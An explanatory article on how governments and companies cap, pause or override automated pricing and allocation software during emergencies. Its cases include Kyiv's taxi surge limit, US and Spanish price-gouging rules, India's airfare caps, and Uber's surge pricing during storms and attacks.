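# Hard caps and overrides on automated optimizers during emergencies and crises

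## What is an automated optimizer, and why would anyone limit one in an emergency?

An automated optimizer is software that repeatedly chooses prices, trades or allocations to score as high as possible on an objective its operator has set. Ride-hailing companies use it to set fares, investment firms to buy and sell shares, grid operators to decide which power stations run, and ambulance services to decide which crew goes where. Operators usually let it run, but during wars, storms, blackouts and market panics, companies and governments often intervene. They may cap the values it can choose, pause it, replace it with a simpler rule, or return the decision to people.

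In Kyiv, as of autumn 2026, the metro serves only its underground stations during air-raid alerts. No train crosses the river, so anyone who needs to cross has to go by car, as Finance.ua's *Тарифи на таксі під час тривог можуть обмежити* explained. Managers at the ride-hailing companies Bolt and Uklon say requests for rides rise by 30–50% across the city, and by more than 100% near the railway station, business centres and large housing estates (Твоє місто, *Оператори таксі пояснили, чому під час тривог в Києві зростає вартість поїздки*, 2026). Drivers go offline because of the danger, failing satellite navigation and difficult traffic. Pricing software automatically raises fares to draw drivers to the districts with the greatest shortage of cars, and lowers them once supply and demand balance again.

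Taxi fares in Kyiv go up several-fold each time an alert cuts the metro link between the city's two riverbanks, according to Шульга in *Уряд і сервіси таксі домовилися про обмеження цін у Києві*. On the evening of 8 October, during emergency power cuts, with the metro halted and trams and trolleybuses disrupted, some trips cost as much as 1,300 hryvnias, according to РБК-Україна's *У Києві встановлять стелю цін на таксі під час тривог*.

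On 27 October, the day a Russian attack closed one of the city's main bridges, the government announced an agreement with the ride-hailing companies Bolt, Uklon, Uber and OPTI to cap the extra charge for high demand at 75% of the base fare. The surge multiplier, the factor by which a company raises its normal fare when demand exceeds supply, therefore may not go above 1.75. Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi gave the example of a trip that normally costs 200 hryvnias, which may now cost at most 350.

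### Objectives, constraints and caps that bind

The objective is the quantity that the software makes as large as it can. For a ride-hailing company it might be revenue, or the number of completed trips. Uklon put its own aim in ordinary words: to offer a fare that the passenger will pay and the driver will accept. A constraint is a condition that every permitted choice has to meet. With both in place, the whole problem fits on one line:

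choose *a* to maximise E[*S*(*a*) | *x*], subject to *a* ≤ *c*

Here *a* is the action, such as the fare for one trip, and *x* is the information available when the software chooses it, such as open requests and free cars nearby. *S*(*a*) is the score that results from the action. Nobody knows that score in advance, so the software uses E, the average over the outcomes its model treats as possible, weighted by how likely each one is. The hard cap, *c*, is a limit the optimizer may not exceed, even when doing so would improve the expected score.

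A cap binds when the optimizer would otherwise have gone past it. On the 200-hryvnia trip with its limit of 350, the cap changes nothing if the highest expected score is at a fare of 280, but if it is at 500, the software has to stop at 350. A cap can therefore be in the code all year and change fares on only a few nights.

The effect of a fare cap on those nights depends on how drivers respond. Suppose (the figures are invented) that in one district during an alert, 180 − 0.2*p* people want a ride and 20 + 0.12*p* drivers are willing to come, where *p* is the fare in hryvnias. At a fare of 500, both numbers are 80, so 80 people travel. At the capped fare of 350, 110 people want a ride but only 62 drivers come, so 48 people go without and there are 18 fewer trips than at 500. Those who do travel pay 150 hryvnias less, and some of them could not have paid 500.

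If instead exactly 62 drivers will work under missile fire, whatever the fare, the price without a cap rises to 590, at which point only 62 people still want to travel. With the cap, 62 people also travel, so the cap changes who gets the trips and what they pay, but not the number of trips.

Much of the dispute over emergency price caps is about which of these two districts is more realistic. Uklon argued for the first, warning in September that drivers would refuse orders under a cap and that ride-hailing during alerts would in effect stop. The company has an obvious interest in that answer, but it could still be right. The only relevant fact Bolt and Uklon gave in Твоє місто's report is that the total number of completed trips falls slightly during alerts, even with fares free to rise. This is consistent with high fares keeping a great many drivers on the road, or hardly any.

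A cap of this kind is a multiple of a normal fare, so it must be clear what the normal fare is. In the United States, Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft quote different customers very different prices for identical trips. A passenger facing such pricing would struggle to work out what 1.75 times the normal fare should be. A signed promise also becomes a hard cap only once each company's code enforces the limit. Two days after the Kyiv announcement, Regionews.UA's *Меморандум не допоміг* reported that fares had risen again during alerts, though a rise alone doesn't break the agreement, which allows increases of up to 75%.

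### The kinds of system

The first of four groups is pricing software, which sets ride-hailing fares, air fares, hotel rates and prices in online shops. Because its output is a price, a cap is easy to state.

Trading software places orders to buy and sell securities. Its objective may be profit or another goal, such as selling a large block of shares without pushing the price down. It acts in fractions of a second, and the limits on it usually come from the exchange and apply to every trader at once.

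Power dispatch means choosing which generators run, and how hard, so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. A grid operator's software typically solves this problem every few minutes. Even on an ordinary day, it must satisfy many constraints, because each power line can carry only so much. An emergency limit differs in having a trigger, the measurable condition or official act that brings it into force, and an exit rule, which ends it.

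The last group of optimizers allocates things without charging for them. They match donated organs to patients, send ambulances to calls, or route cars around traffic jams. Because there is no price to cap, people who want to limit these systems have to change the order of priority, reserve part of the supply, or remove some of the options.

### Four reasons for a limit

One reason to limit an optimizer in an emergency is that its inputs lie outside past experience. A pricing model uses earlier trips to estimate how many more drivers a higher fare will bring. Uklon lists rush hours, bad weather, roadworks, shelling and curfews among the things that can move a fare, and each of the first three has probably supplied far more data than shelling. A driver who would weigh the fare against an evening at home on a wet Friday has to weigh it against the chance of dying during a missile alert, when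 navigation may not work. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. A regime change is a change large enough that the old rules or data no longer fit.

In this case the prediction, E in the formula, is wrong, and the software may keep raising the fare to attract drivers who are not coming. A cap limits the damage from such an error even when nobody knows beforehand what the error will be, but it does not correct the prediction.

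A separate reason for limits is that fast systems react to one another. Suppose two online sellers offer the same generator, and one program sets its price at 1.25 times its rival's while the other sets its price at 0.99 times the first. Each round of repricing multiplies both prices by 1.2375, so after ten rounds they are more than eight times their starting level. Neither program has made a forecasting mistake, and an engineer who tested either one alone would find nothing wrong, because the failure comes from their interaction. The best-known case from finance is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Ride-hailing could produce a milder version: if a higher fare at Bolt pulls drivers away from Uklon, Uklon's software detects a shortage and raises its own fare. A cap on either competitor's price stops the climb.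 If the cheaper generator is capped at 300 dollars, for example, the more expensive one can go no higher than 375.

Sometimes the software predicts well and no loop forms, but people still object to the result because the objective omits need or fairness. The system distinguishes a request from someone going to dialysis from a request from someone leaving a restaurant only by the fare each will accept, which depends on income as well as urgency. The fault is in the score, *S*, and more data will not fix it, because a better forecast of what people will pay only helps the system pursue the same incomplete goal more efficiently.

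A cap is a crude way to account for a value the optimizer leaves out. *Міністр Калашник* (Бережна, 2026) reports that Mykola Kalashnyk, the Ukrainian minister responsible for transport, said the Kyiv agreement aimed to keep rides more affordable during emergencies. Uklon would reply that its pricing also serves people in need, by giving them a way home when no other exists. Both are claims about fairness, the first about who can afford a ride and the second about whether one is available.

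The remaining reason is that people need time to think. A trader who suspects that a price feed is faulty needs a few minutes to check it, and a trading program can send thousands of orders in that time. Even if the software turns out to be right, the problem is that its decisions take effect before anyone competent to judge them can review them.

### A cap, a pause, a replacement rule, a handover

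Because the failures differ, no one tool suits them all.

A cap lets the optimizer keep running within a limit. It is quick to introduce and keeps most of what the software does well, which is valuable in a city full of closed roads. Its weakness is that it usually limits one variable and leaves the rest free. Once the fare reaches the cap, the app still chooses which passenger gets the car, and if it is designed to maximize revenue, it will favour the longer trip. The Kyiv agreement also deliberately leaves room for higher offers. On services where passengers name their own price, the app may recommend no more than 1.75 times the base fare, but passengers may offer up to twice the base fare. For the 200-hryvnia trip, a passenger could offer 400 hryvnias instead of 350 and get ahead of someone who can't afford the extra 50.

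A pause stops the software's output for a time without replacing it. It is the natural response to runaway interaction and to having too little time to think. It suits share trading, where a few minutes without a sale harm few people, but it is a very poor fit for a taxi app during an air raid. A grid operator cannot simply pause its dispatch software, because electricity supply and demand have to match from second to second whether or not the software is running.

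A replacement rule is a simpler rule that takes over from the optimizer, such as charging everyone the base fare and sending the nearest car to whoever has waited longest. It lacks the fine adjustment that made the optimizer useful, but people can predict what it will do, and it does not depend on a model that may no longer work in the emergency. Somebody has to write and test the rule beforehand.

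A handover gives the choice to people. A dispatcher who hears that a hospital has lost power can act on it at once, while the software may have no field in which to record it. But dispatchers cannot assign cars one at a time in a city of about three million. People can still take over part of the problem, and the Kyiv agreement is a small step in that direction. Under it, the companies are to share, where possible, summary data on the districts with the highest demand, which planners can use when they arrange public transport.

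The last three tools are overrides, which are decisions made outside the optimizer that replace or suspend its output. A cap is milder because the optimizer still produces the output.

### Detecting, responding and declaring

Arguments about emergency limits tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether something has changed, what the system should do about it, and who decides that an emergency exists.

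Kyiv's pricing software already detects shortages of cars, but a shortage doesn't necessarily mean danger. The end of a football match and the start of a missile alert can both produce many requests and few drivers. Uber described the same mechanism after its fares quadrupled during a hostage siege in Sydney in December 2014. In an apology to customers quoted in The Next Web's *Uber apologizes for raising fares during the Sydney Siege* (2014), the company said that surge pricing begins automatically once requests outstrip the cars on the road. Statistical methods can pick up subtler changes, but with some delay and some false alarms.

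Even if the software could recognise an air raid perfectly, detection alone would not determine how it should respond. The Ukrainian government settled on a fare multiplier of 1.75, but it could have chosen 1 or 3, or left fares alone and paid drivers a bonus out of public money. Each option strikes a different balance among the number of trips, what passengers pay and who bears the cost, and choosing the right one takes judgement as well as evidence.

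In Kyiv, the fare cap starts with an official red-level alert, so the companies do not have to judge the danger themselves. It lasts until public transport and traffic over the bridges have fully resumed, and for at least two hours after the all-clear. If the all-clear comes at 20:00 and transport and bridge traffic have fully resumed by 20:40, the cap ends at 22:00. If they do not fully resume until 23:30, the cap lasts until then.

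A trigger tied only to the red alert would miss a power cut that stops the metro on a night without an alert, so the prime minister's description of the agreement also covered stoppages of public transport and other force majeure affecting movement around the capital. This wording covers more of the occasions when people are stranded. It is harder to apply, because someone has to decide that "other force majeure" has begun, whereas anyone can check when a red alert began. The companies have the best data for making that decision, but they also earn more per trip until it is made.

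## What do price-gouging laws require of pricing software?

The Kyiv cap binds only the four companies that agreed to it, whereas price-gouging laws bind every seller they cover. Price gouging means raising the price of needed goods or services in an emergency beyond what law or custom allows, and most American states have a law against it. Legislators usually wrote these laws with shopkeepers in mind, but the same rules apply to an automated optimizer that changes thousands of prices an hour. A shopkeeper can read the statute and use common sense, but somebody has to turn it into dates, places and numbers before an optimizer can apply it.

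To apply a price-gouging law, pricing software needs five pieces of information: the trigger, which determines when the limit starts; the goods and services covered; the baseline, which is the pre-emergency price used to calculate the cap; the permitted increase above that baseline; and the defences, which are reasons, such as higher costs, that excuse a seller who exceeds the cap. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit included all five in its summary of Kentucky's law in *Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021), a dispute over sales on Amazon. California's Penal Code 396 and New York's General Business Law 396-r define them differently.

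| | Kentucky | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Emergency declared by the governor or the US Department of Homeland Security | Emergency declared by the president, the governor or local officials | An "abnormal disruption of the market", such as a storm, power failure, strike or war |
| Covered | Emergency, medical and clean-up supplies, among others | Food, fuel, medical supplies, building materials, transport, housing and hotel rooms, among others | Goods and services vital to health, safety or welfare |
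| Baseline price | Price before the declaration | Price immediately before the declaration | Seller's price just before the disruption, or the price of similar goods nearby |
| Permitted increase | Anything not "grossly in excess"; up to 10% is always safe | 10% | Anything not "unconscionably excessive" |
| Defences | Higher costs; fluctuations in the wider market or season | Higher costs of supplies, labour or materials | Unchanged profit margin; costs outside the seller's control |

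### Ten per cent or "unconscionably excessive"

California's 10% limit can be coded almost as written. If a generator sold for 500 dollars just before the declaration, the hard cap is 550. Record-keeping is harder. The seller needs a reliable log of what it charged just before the declaration, a way to tell whether each sale falls in the emergency area, and someone to watch for extensions, since the limit often continues past the first 30 days. A product that the seller did not stock before the emergency has no baseline price, so California allows up to 50% above what the seller paid for it.

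New York's price-gouging law sets no percentage limit on price increases. A court decides whether a price was unconscionably excessive, and a gross disparity between the prices before and after the disruption counts as evidence that it was. An engineer therefore has to guess what price a judge would find excessive and set the cap somewhat below it. The law's trigger is also vague. A storm or power failure can bring the law into force without an official declaration, so a company can't rely on a feed of declarations to know when to apply the cap.

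The vague standard has one advantage when software sets prices. In a shortage, an optimizer with a 10% limit will tend to raise every covered price by the full 10%, while a limit with no number gives it no such target. But a company that wants to comply still needs a number, and in a 2014 agreement New York's attorney general gave Uber a formula.

Legal allowances for higher costs are hard to program. Suppose a shop buys a respirator for 6 dollars and sells it for 10, and during a wildfire its supplier starts charging 12. California lets the shop add its customary markup to the new cost and then charge up to 10% above the total. The cap is 17.60 dollars if the software calculates the markup as a fixed 4 dollars, but 22 dollars if it calculates it as two-thirds of the cost. Ride-hailing costs are also hard to classify. When most of a higher fare goes to the driver, the company can describe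 the increase as a labour cost, even though its own software set the driver's pay.

Pricing programs usually raise prices because demand exceeds supply, rather than because costs have risen. Kentucky's exception for market fluctuations comes closest to accepting high demand as a justification, but it fits automated pricing poorly. If two sellers' programs keep repricing against each other, each seller can claim that it only followed the market. A court might well reject that defense, but the statute was written before a single seller's software could push up the market price in an afternoon.

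The United States has no general federal ban on price gouging, so the issue is left mostly to the states. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can designate scarce materials that nobody may then hoard for resale above prevailing market prices. The government used that power for masks and other medical supplies in March 2020, but not for hotel rooms. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it does not stop a company from raising its own prices independently during a flood.

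### India's caps by distance

India avoided the problem of the baseline price by setting fixed maximum airfares. In early December 2025 IndiGo, the country's largest airline, cancelled thousands of flights after new rules on pilots' rest left it short of crews, and fares on the remaining flights rose sharply. On 6 December the Ministry of Civil Aviation capped fares by distance: 7,500 rupees for flights of up to 500 kilometres, 12,000 for up to 1,000, 15,000 for up to 1,500, and 18,000 for longer flights. The caps excluded taxes and airport charges and did not apply to business class.

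An airline's software needs only the length of the route to apply such a cap, so it needs no price history and there is no average to dispute. But the cap doesn't track normal fares closely. On a short route that normally costs 3,000 rupees, the fare could still rise to two and a half times its usual level, whereas a 10% limit on increases would have stopped it at 3,300. On a busy route where late bookers ordinarily pay 9,000, the same cap would push the fare below normal. A flight of 510 kilometres could also cost 4,500 rupees more than one of 490.

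The caps stayed in force for about fifteen weeks, until 23 March 2026, long after IndiGo had restored most of its schedule. This can easily happen when a cap's terms don't refer to the emergency.

### Spain's decree against automated price rises

Spain's government openly aimed its rule at software. Its first attempt came after the Valencia floods of October 2024, when it banned abusive increases in personalised prices during emergencies declared by the civil-protection authorities, according to ECC-Spain's *Spain promotes greater consumer protection by prohibiting abusive price increases*. Price-gouging laws limit the price itself in an emergency, even if every customer pays the same, while laws on prices based on personal data, such as New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, apply all year and deal with how a seller sets a price for a particular customer.

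The Valencia rule covered only the overlap between these two subjects, and that overlap turned out to be small. An airline program that raises fares for everyone because many people are searching for flights does not personalise prices. The Ministerio de la Presidencia's *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo* (2026), the government's impact assessment of its next decree, acknowledged that price increases had continued through algorithms that respond to total demand.

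The trigger was also too narrow. On 18 January 2026, a train crash at Adamuz, near Córdoba, closed the high-speed line between Madrid and Andalusia. The Valencia rule did not apply because the crash was an accident, not a civil-protection emergency. According to the assessment, air fares between Seville and Madrid doubled even though the airlines had no new costs.

Royal Decree-Law 4/2026, of 10 February, closed both gaps. It covered every method of setting a price, and it added accidents, technical failures, force majeure and other unforeseen events to the list of emergencies. The cap was

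*c* = min(*M*, 1.5 × *A*)

where *M* is the highest price at which the seller offered the product in the 30 days before the emergency, and *A* is the average price over the same days. Take a hotel that charged 60 euros on 25 nights and 90 on the other five. Its average is 65 euros and one and a half times that is 97.50, so the cap is its old maximum of 90. If it had charged 120 on those five nights, the average would be 70, and the cap would be 105 instead of 120.

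The limit of 150% of the average is aimed at sellers whose prices vary widely. A program that tries many prices in a month will probably have charged at least one very high fare, for example to the last passenger on a Friday evening flight, and a cap at the old maximum would let it charge everyone that fare. In the parliamentary debate published by the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the Podemos deputy Sánchez Serna said the average fare from Málaga to Madrid had risen from 37 euros to 147 after the crash. If 37 euros was also the average for the previous 30 days, the decree would have allowed at most 55.50 euros.

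The decree allowed exceptions to the formula. ECC-Spain's *Spain may limit prices in emergencies to prevent abusive pricing for consumers* explains that sellers of seasonal goods could use the price from the same period of the previous year, adjusted for inflation. Any seller could exceed the cap to cover a proven rise in costs, or to bring in new supply that eased the shortage, provided its profit margin did not grow. Customers who had paid too much were to get the difference back automatically. The government could also make companies show their average and maximum prices for the previous 30 days, which customers would need to check the cap.

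The limit took effect only once the cabinet activated it and defined its scope and dates, according to Augusta Abogados' *Real Decreto-ley 4/2026* (2026), a law firm's client briefing. Capping air fares also required the European Commission's express authorisation, because European Union law leaves airlines free to set their own fares. A special clause applied the cap to substitutes for the suspended trains until 18 February, but it could not yet cover flights, the most obvious substitute, even though a jump in air fares had prompted the decree.

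The Spanish cabinet used its new power once, to cap hotel prices after Storm Leonardo. The storm dropped up to 700 litres of rain per square metre on parts of southern Spain in 48 hours. On 4 February, the authorities began to evacuate Grazalema and other towns because the saturated ground might give way, and hotels in nearby Ronda filled up. On 17 February, the cabinet capped the price of lodging in fourteen municipalities of Andalusia and Extremadura. The agreement, published the next day as BOE's *Resolución de 17 de febrero de 2026* (2026), ran until 25 February and used 6 January to 4 February as its baseline period.

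It also set a numerical threshold that any official could check. A municipality qualified only if it still had more than 10 evacuees and they made up at least 0.1% of its population. A village of 1,000 people would need 11, and a town of 50,000 would need 50.

The cap came two weeks after the first evacuations. The cabinet defended the delay by arguing that prices can rise faster late in an emergency, when the few people still displaced have little choice of where to stay. That is plausible, but the agreement included no figures to support it. The hotel association CEHAT (2026) objected to the measure, and the cabinet praised lodging businesses in its text for housing most evacuees on fair terms.

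On 26 February Pablo Bustinduy, the consumer minister, told Congress that no price rises above the limits had come to light and that the regulation had worked. At most, this shows that hotels obeyed it. If they did not intend to raise their prices, the result would have been the same without a cap. Nobody compared the fourteen municipalities with similar towns outside the scheme, and the impact assessment had ruled out a later evaluation.

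Congress debated the decree that same day, the day after the hotel cap expired. Bustinduy blamed automated pricing systems with no limits. During the national blackout of 2025, he said, rides that normally cost 25 euros had gone up to 90. Lago Peñas, of the left-wing alliance Sumar, described fares from Vigo to Madrid rising from 50 euros to 500 when wildfires stopped the trains in August 2025. His party had complained to the aviation safety agency, which replied that the airlines' pricing was legal. Supporters wanted to change the law because it allowed software to set such prices.

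Flores Juberías, of the far-right party Vox, accepted that airline algorithms had raised fares after the Adamuz crash, but he said the companies had corrected them within a day. Iberia had added seats and capped its economy fares at 150 euros, then at 99. On Sánchez Serna's figures, even 99 euros is well above what the decree would have allowed. Flores Juberías also objected that the only businesses the government had managed to cap were family guesthouses, in towns with no Hilton or Ritz. The objection was fair, because the minister had just said that multinational platforms with opaque algorithms were the real culprits. But he was wrong to claim that the decree could never have applied to Adamuz without a civil-protection emergency. The Valencia rule had that defect, but the decree expressly named the crash.

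Alía Aguado, speaking for the conservative People's Party, objected that nobody could calculate the baseline price because the decree took no account of location, sales channels, discounts or seasonal sales. The objection is overstated for a guesthouse with a dozen rooms, where the owner can look up last month's rates. It is stronger for an airline, because the price of a seat depends on the flight and on how early the passenger books, and the formula does not specify whether a ticket bought the night before is the same service as one bought in the autumn. She also feared that the phrase "other unforeseen circumstances" would let ministers fix prices whenever they liked.

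The Catalan party Junts agreed that emergencies call for some such mechanism. Its deputy Cruset Domènech wanted Congress to design it, with objective conditions for activating a cap and parliamentary control over its use. He complained that the decree had no time limits, which was only partly right. Each cabinet agreement had to state when the cap began and ended, but the cabinet chose those dates, along with the emergency and the sector.

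The decree failed by 177 votes to 172, with one abstention. Junts, whose seven seats could have reversed the result, accepted emergency price caps in principle but helped to end this one over who would control it. BOE's *Resolución de 26 de febrero de 2026* (2026) made the repeal official.

Before the decree, Bustinduy's ministry had already begun a different approach in a draft law on sustainable consumption. ECC-Spain reported that under the draft, companies would have to announce a price range for the whole period a product is on sale and could not charge more than its maximum. Such a limit would already be in force when an emergency began, so it would not need a trigger.

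### When the platform and the seller share the decision

Cruset Domènech also asked how the Spanish cap would treat travel agents, who sell at prices they do not set. American courts have faced the same question about Amazon and Airbnb.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Kentucky's attorney general, Daniel Cameron, received complaints about markups of up to 1,951% on masks and other essentials on Amazon. He subpoenaed six Kentucky businesses that sold on the site. Their trade association, the Online Merchants Guild, sued in federal court, arguing that Amazon left Guild members no way to obey Kentucky law without changing their prices everywhere. The Guild said that a seller proposes one price for the whole country, which Amazon accepts or rejects, and that the seller cannot charge less in Kentucky or stop selling there.

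The Sixth Circuit considered a hypothetical shop in Lexington, Kentucky, that sells a widget on Amazon for $5 and raises the price to $50 when the governor declares an emergency. To be safe under Kentucky law, the shop has to lower the price to $5.50. Because Amazon shows one price to everyone, the Kentucky limit also caps what the shop can charge buyers in Oregon, Florida and every other state.

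The trial court had found this unconstitutional because the US Constitution bars a state from controlling trade wholly outside its borders. Orrick's *Court of Appeals to Decide Whether Kentucky Price Gouging Statute Violates Commerce* (2020) reported that the court worried suppliers would have to check with every state before listing a product. Thirty-one states and the District of Columbia backed Kentucky on appeal. The trial court's reasoning might have stopped them from policing online prices at all. *Price Gouging and the Amazon Marketplace* (Levitan, 2022) argues that the Constitution allows states to police those prices.

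In April 2021 the Sixth Circuit lifted the trial court's order. It accepted that Kentucky's law would in practice set a national maximum price. But it reasoned that the Constitution bars only direct or inevitable effects on other states, and this effect depended entirely on how Amazon chose to design its marketplace. If Amazon let sellers set a price for each state, or withhold goods from some states, the effect outside Kentucky would almost disappear. The ruling was preliminary, concerned Kentucky sellers and Kentucky buyers, and relied on the Guild's description of how Amazon works.

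The court's reasoning matters more to designers of pricing software than the result does. A company cannot count on the excuse that its system is unable to charge different prices in different places, because the court treated that limitation as a decision the company could reverse. Until the company reverses it, the whole catalogue has to follow the strictest law in force anywhere. If there are emergencies in Kentucky, where a 10% increase is safe, and in Alabama, where a rise of 25% over the previous month's average puts a seller under suspicion, a single national price has to stay within 10%, even for buyers in the 48 states with no emergency. Bloomberg Opinion's *Price Gouging Laws Create a Headache for Amazon* called the court's answers plausible but badly suited to the internet age. Maintaining a table of fifty rules, updated whenever a governor signs a declaration, would be routine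 engineering for Amazon but a real burden for a small merchant.

In Kentucky the attorney general pursued the sellers, although Amazon had final control over their prices. Los Angeles pursued the platform instead. Governor Gavin Newsom declared an emergency on 7 January 2025, the day the Palisades and Eaton fires broke out, which brought California's 10% limit on price increases into force. In July the city sued Airbnb over rentals whose prices had risen by more than that. FOX 11's *Airbnb facing lawsuit for allegedly price gouging during LA wildfires* reported that the complaint covered more than 2,000 properties, and later reports put the number above 2,600.

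Airbnb answered that hosts set the prices. The Daily Journal's *LA says Airbnb didn't do enough to halt price-gouging* (2025) reported that Airbnb had told hosts they could not charge more than 10% above their 7 January rates, and that California's attorney general had praised it for doing so. LAist's *LA sues Airbnb, accusing rental platform of price gouging after wildfires* reported that the city attorney, Hydee Feldstein Soto, acknowledged that Airbnb had taken steps but said illegal prices were still appearing on the site. Hosts can ignore a message, but a check in the listing software that refused any price above the limit would have been a hard cap.

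The city's argument also relies on Smart Pricing, an automated optimizer that Airbnb offers hosts to adjust nightly rates to demand. The city contends that Airbnb itself sets the price when a host switches the tool on, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto's Lawsuit Against Airbnb*. At a hearing on 22 June 2026, Airbnb's lawyers replied that the tool is optional and that no case law requires the company to police what hosts charge with it (Varona, 2026, *Airbnb Seeks Toss Of Calif.'s Wildfire Price-Gouging Suit*).

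Judge Robert Broadbelt let Los Angeles's price-gouging suit against Airbnb proceed without having to decide who sets a Smart Pricing rate. He ruled that even if hosts set the prices, the city could sue over Airbnb's own part in advertising them and charging for the rentals, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbnb Must Face LA Lawsuit Alleging Price Gouging During 2025 Wildfires* (2026). At the start of July 2026, the suit was still pending and the city had not yet proved any of its allegations. If the judge's view holds, a platform that displays a price and collects the money may be liable for it whether a person or a program chose the figure.

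The baseline price could become contentious as evidence comes in. State and local officials extended the emergency several times, and 7 January 2025 was a Tuesday outside the holiday season. A nightly rate from that date is probably a low baseline for a weekend in July, and Smart Pricing would normally have raised the summer rate even without a fire. Spain's decree addressed this by letting sellers use the previous year's price for the same season.

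Other cases have ended sooner. In May 2026 the city announced that the rental company Blueground would repay fire survivors in full and pay the city and county a further 1.2 million dollars, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Recovers Full Restitution for Fire Survivors* (2026). The announcement came sixteen months after the fires, so families who needed housing in January 2025 had already had to pay the higher rent or look elsewhere. The city attorney is also seeking a change in state law. Her monthly report to the city council, the Los Angeles City Attorney's *Public Report Re* (2026), lists a legislative proposal that her office drew up in October 2025.

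## How have companies capped their own pricing software?

Uber agreed to build an emergency limit into its pricing software after a storm, a public row and a warning from a prosecutor. This was more than ten years before the Los Angeles fires, over which the city is suing Airbnb for leaving illegal prices on its site.

### From Hurricane Sandy to the New York agreement

Hurricane Sandy hit New York on 29 October 2012. For most of the next day, Uber charged passengers the normal fare but paid drivers double. In Uber's *Hurricane Sandy / Pricing Update*, Casabian (2012) said this tripled the number of cars on the road and cost more than $100,000 in extra driver pay in one day. On 31 October Uber brought surge pricing back but waived its own fees so that drivers received the whole fare. It argued that without higher fares it would have less than half as many drivers to meet several times the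 usual demand.

These figures come from a company defending an unpopular decision, and some drivers would probably have returned anyway once the storm had passed. But the experiment separated what the passenger pays from what the driver earns, which surge pricing normally ties together. For a trip that cost the passenger 20 dollars, the driver received 40 and Uber paid the difference.

In April 2014 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, wrote in The New York Times that Uber might have broken the state's price-gouging law. In July he announced a three-year agreement with the company, effective immediately, according to Vaughan's *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*. It applied statewide to UberX, the standard service, and to the more expensive Uber Black and Uber SUV, Newsday reported. The state's law sets no numerical limit on prices, but the agreement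 included a way to calculate one. During an abnormal disruption of the market, Uber would keep its prices within the range it had charged in the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices.

Newsday took that to mean the three highest prices, while VentureBeat took it to mean the three highest-priced days. City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* reconciled the two by describing the three highest prices "charged on different days". Uber's announcement of its national policy, *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters*, also referred to days.

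A cap that leaves out the three highest prices can be much higher than one that leaves out the three highest days. In an invented example, fares on New Year's Eve reach 6, 5.5, 5 and 4.8 times the normal level at different moments, and fares on the next three most expensive nights peak at 4, 3.6 and 3.5 times. Leaving out the three highest prices removes only part of New Year's Eve and sets the cap at 4.8. Leaving out the three highest days removes New Year's Eve and the two nights ranked after it, so the cap is 3.5. Because the software changes fares so often, a single night could easily account for all three excluded prices.

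Uber extended the rule to every American city where it operated, with a separate calculation for each. The national version left out only non-emergency days, and Uber promised to give its commission on surge trips, 20% of the fare, to the American Red Cross. The donation did not change the passenger's fare or the driver's pay, but it meant that Uber no longer profited from a surge once the cap was in force. Uber still profited from any delay in starting the cap.

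### Two blizzards

Fortune (2015) reported that when a blizzard approached the north-east in January 2015, Uber capped fares at 2.8 times the normal price in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, while Lyft capped them at double the normal price everywhere. Two weeks later, with Massachusetts under a state of emergency, Uber told Boston passengers in its *Severe Weather Update* (2015) that the limit was 2.9 times the normal fare. A trip that normally cost 20 dollars could therefore cost 58. Under California's 10% limit, it could have cost at most 22 dollars, if 20 dollars was also the price just before the declaration.

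The next January, Uber said it would cap UberX at 3.5 times the normal fare and Uber Black at 2.8 times, but only if officials declared a state of emergency or Attorney General Schneiderman told it that the agreement applied. Pennsylvania, Maryland, Virginia and Washington, DC, had already declared emergencies. Hawkins reported in *Uber will only cap surge pricing during the blizzard if New York makes it* that New York's governor had issued only a travel warning. Schneiderman's office would say only that it was open to triggering the agreement.

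He then announced that the cap would begin on Saturday at 8 am and last until Mayor Bill de Blasio lifted the city's snow emergency, according to The Verge. This gave Uber's engineers a start time and a clear condition for ending the cap, but it did not protect passengers who booked before the cap began.

The two months before that storm included Thanksgiving and New Year's Eve. The rule discards the three most expensive days, but a holiday season can easily have more than three busy nights, and the extra ones help keep the cap high. Lyft avoided this problem because its limit did not depend on past prices. By 2016, Hawkins reported, Lyft was turning off its version of surge pricing altogether whenever officials declared a state of emergency.

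### Attacks

A company can schedule a price cap before a blizzard because blizzards are forecast, but an attack comes without warning, so surge pricing runs until someone at the company stops it.

On Monday 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people tried to leave the city centre, Uber's software quadrupled the usual rate per mile and the minimum fare reached 100 Australian dollars, KQED reported. Uber's Sydney office knew about the siege and the fares, because it tweeted that fares had risen to bring more drivers into the area. After an outcry, Uber made rides out of the centre free and refunded the higher fares from earlier in the day. A week later, Uber said in *An Apology* (Curran, 2014) that it had made "the wrong decision" by not stopping surge pricing immediately.

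Uber's Sydney staff knew the facts and chose to let the software run, so better detection would not have helped much. Uber had announced its cap five months earlier, but only for American cities, which left the Sydney office with no equivalent rule to follow. When Uber apologized, it promised a global policy.

Uber cancelled surge pricing during the Paris attacks of November 2015, but Hawkins noted that it still had to deny rumours that it was charging 400 times the normal fare.

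Snopes compiled a timeline of the London Bridge attack of 3 June 2017, which began just after 10 pm. The Metropolitan Police posted their first warning on Twitter at 10:28, and the ambulance service told people to avoid the area at 10:37. Uber suspended surge pricing around the scene at 10:50 and extended the suspension to all of central London by 11:40, according to IBTimes UK's *'Lower than low': Uber slammed for surge pricing during London Bridge attacks*.

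The next day, Elvidge (2017) said in a statement, *London Bridge Attack*, that Uber had acted as soon as it heard of the incident. A spokesperson told Snopes that the company had acted before the first police statement. Uber did act before the police published a statement on their website at 3:58 am, but 22 minutes after they posted a warning on Twitter.

Some passengers said the surge lasted about two hours, and HuffPost reported that many fares more than doubled. The passengers' complaint and Uber's account may both be roughly right, because someone who fled on foot and ordered a car a mile or two away could have been outside the first zone, where surge prices continued for another 50 minutes.

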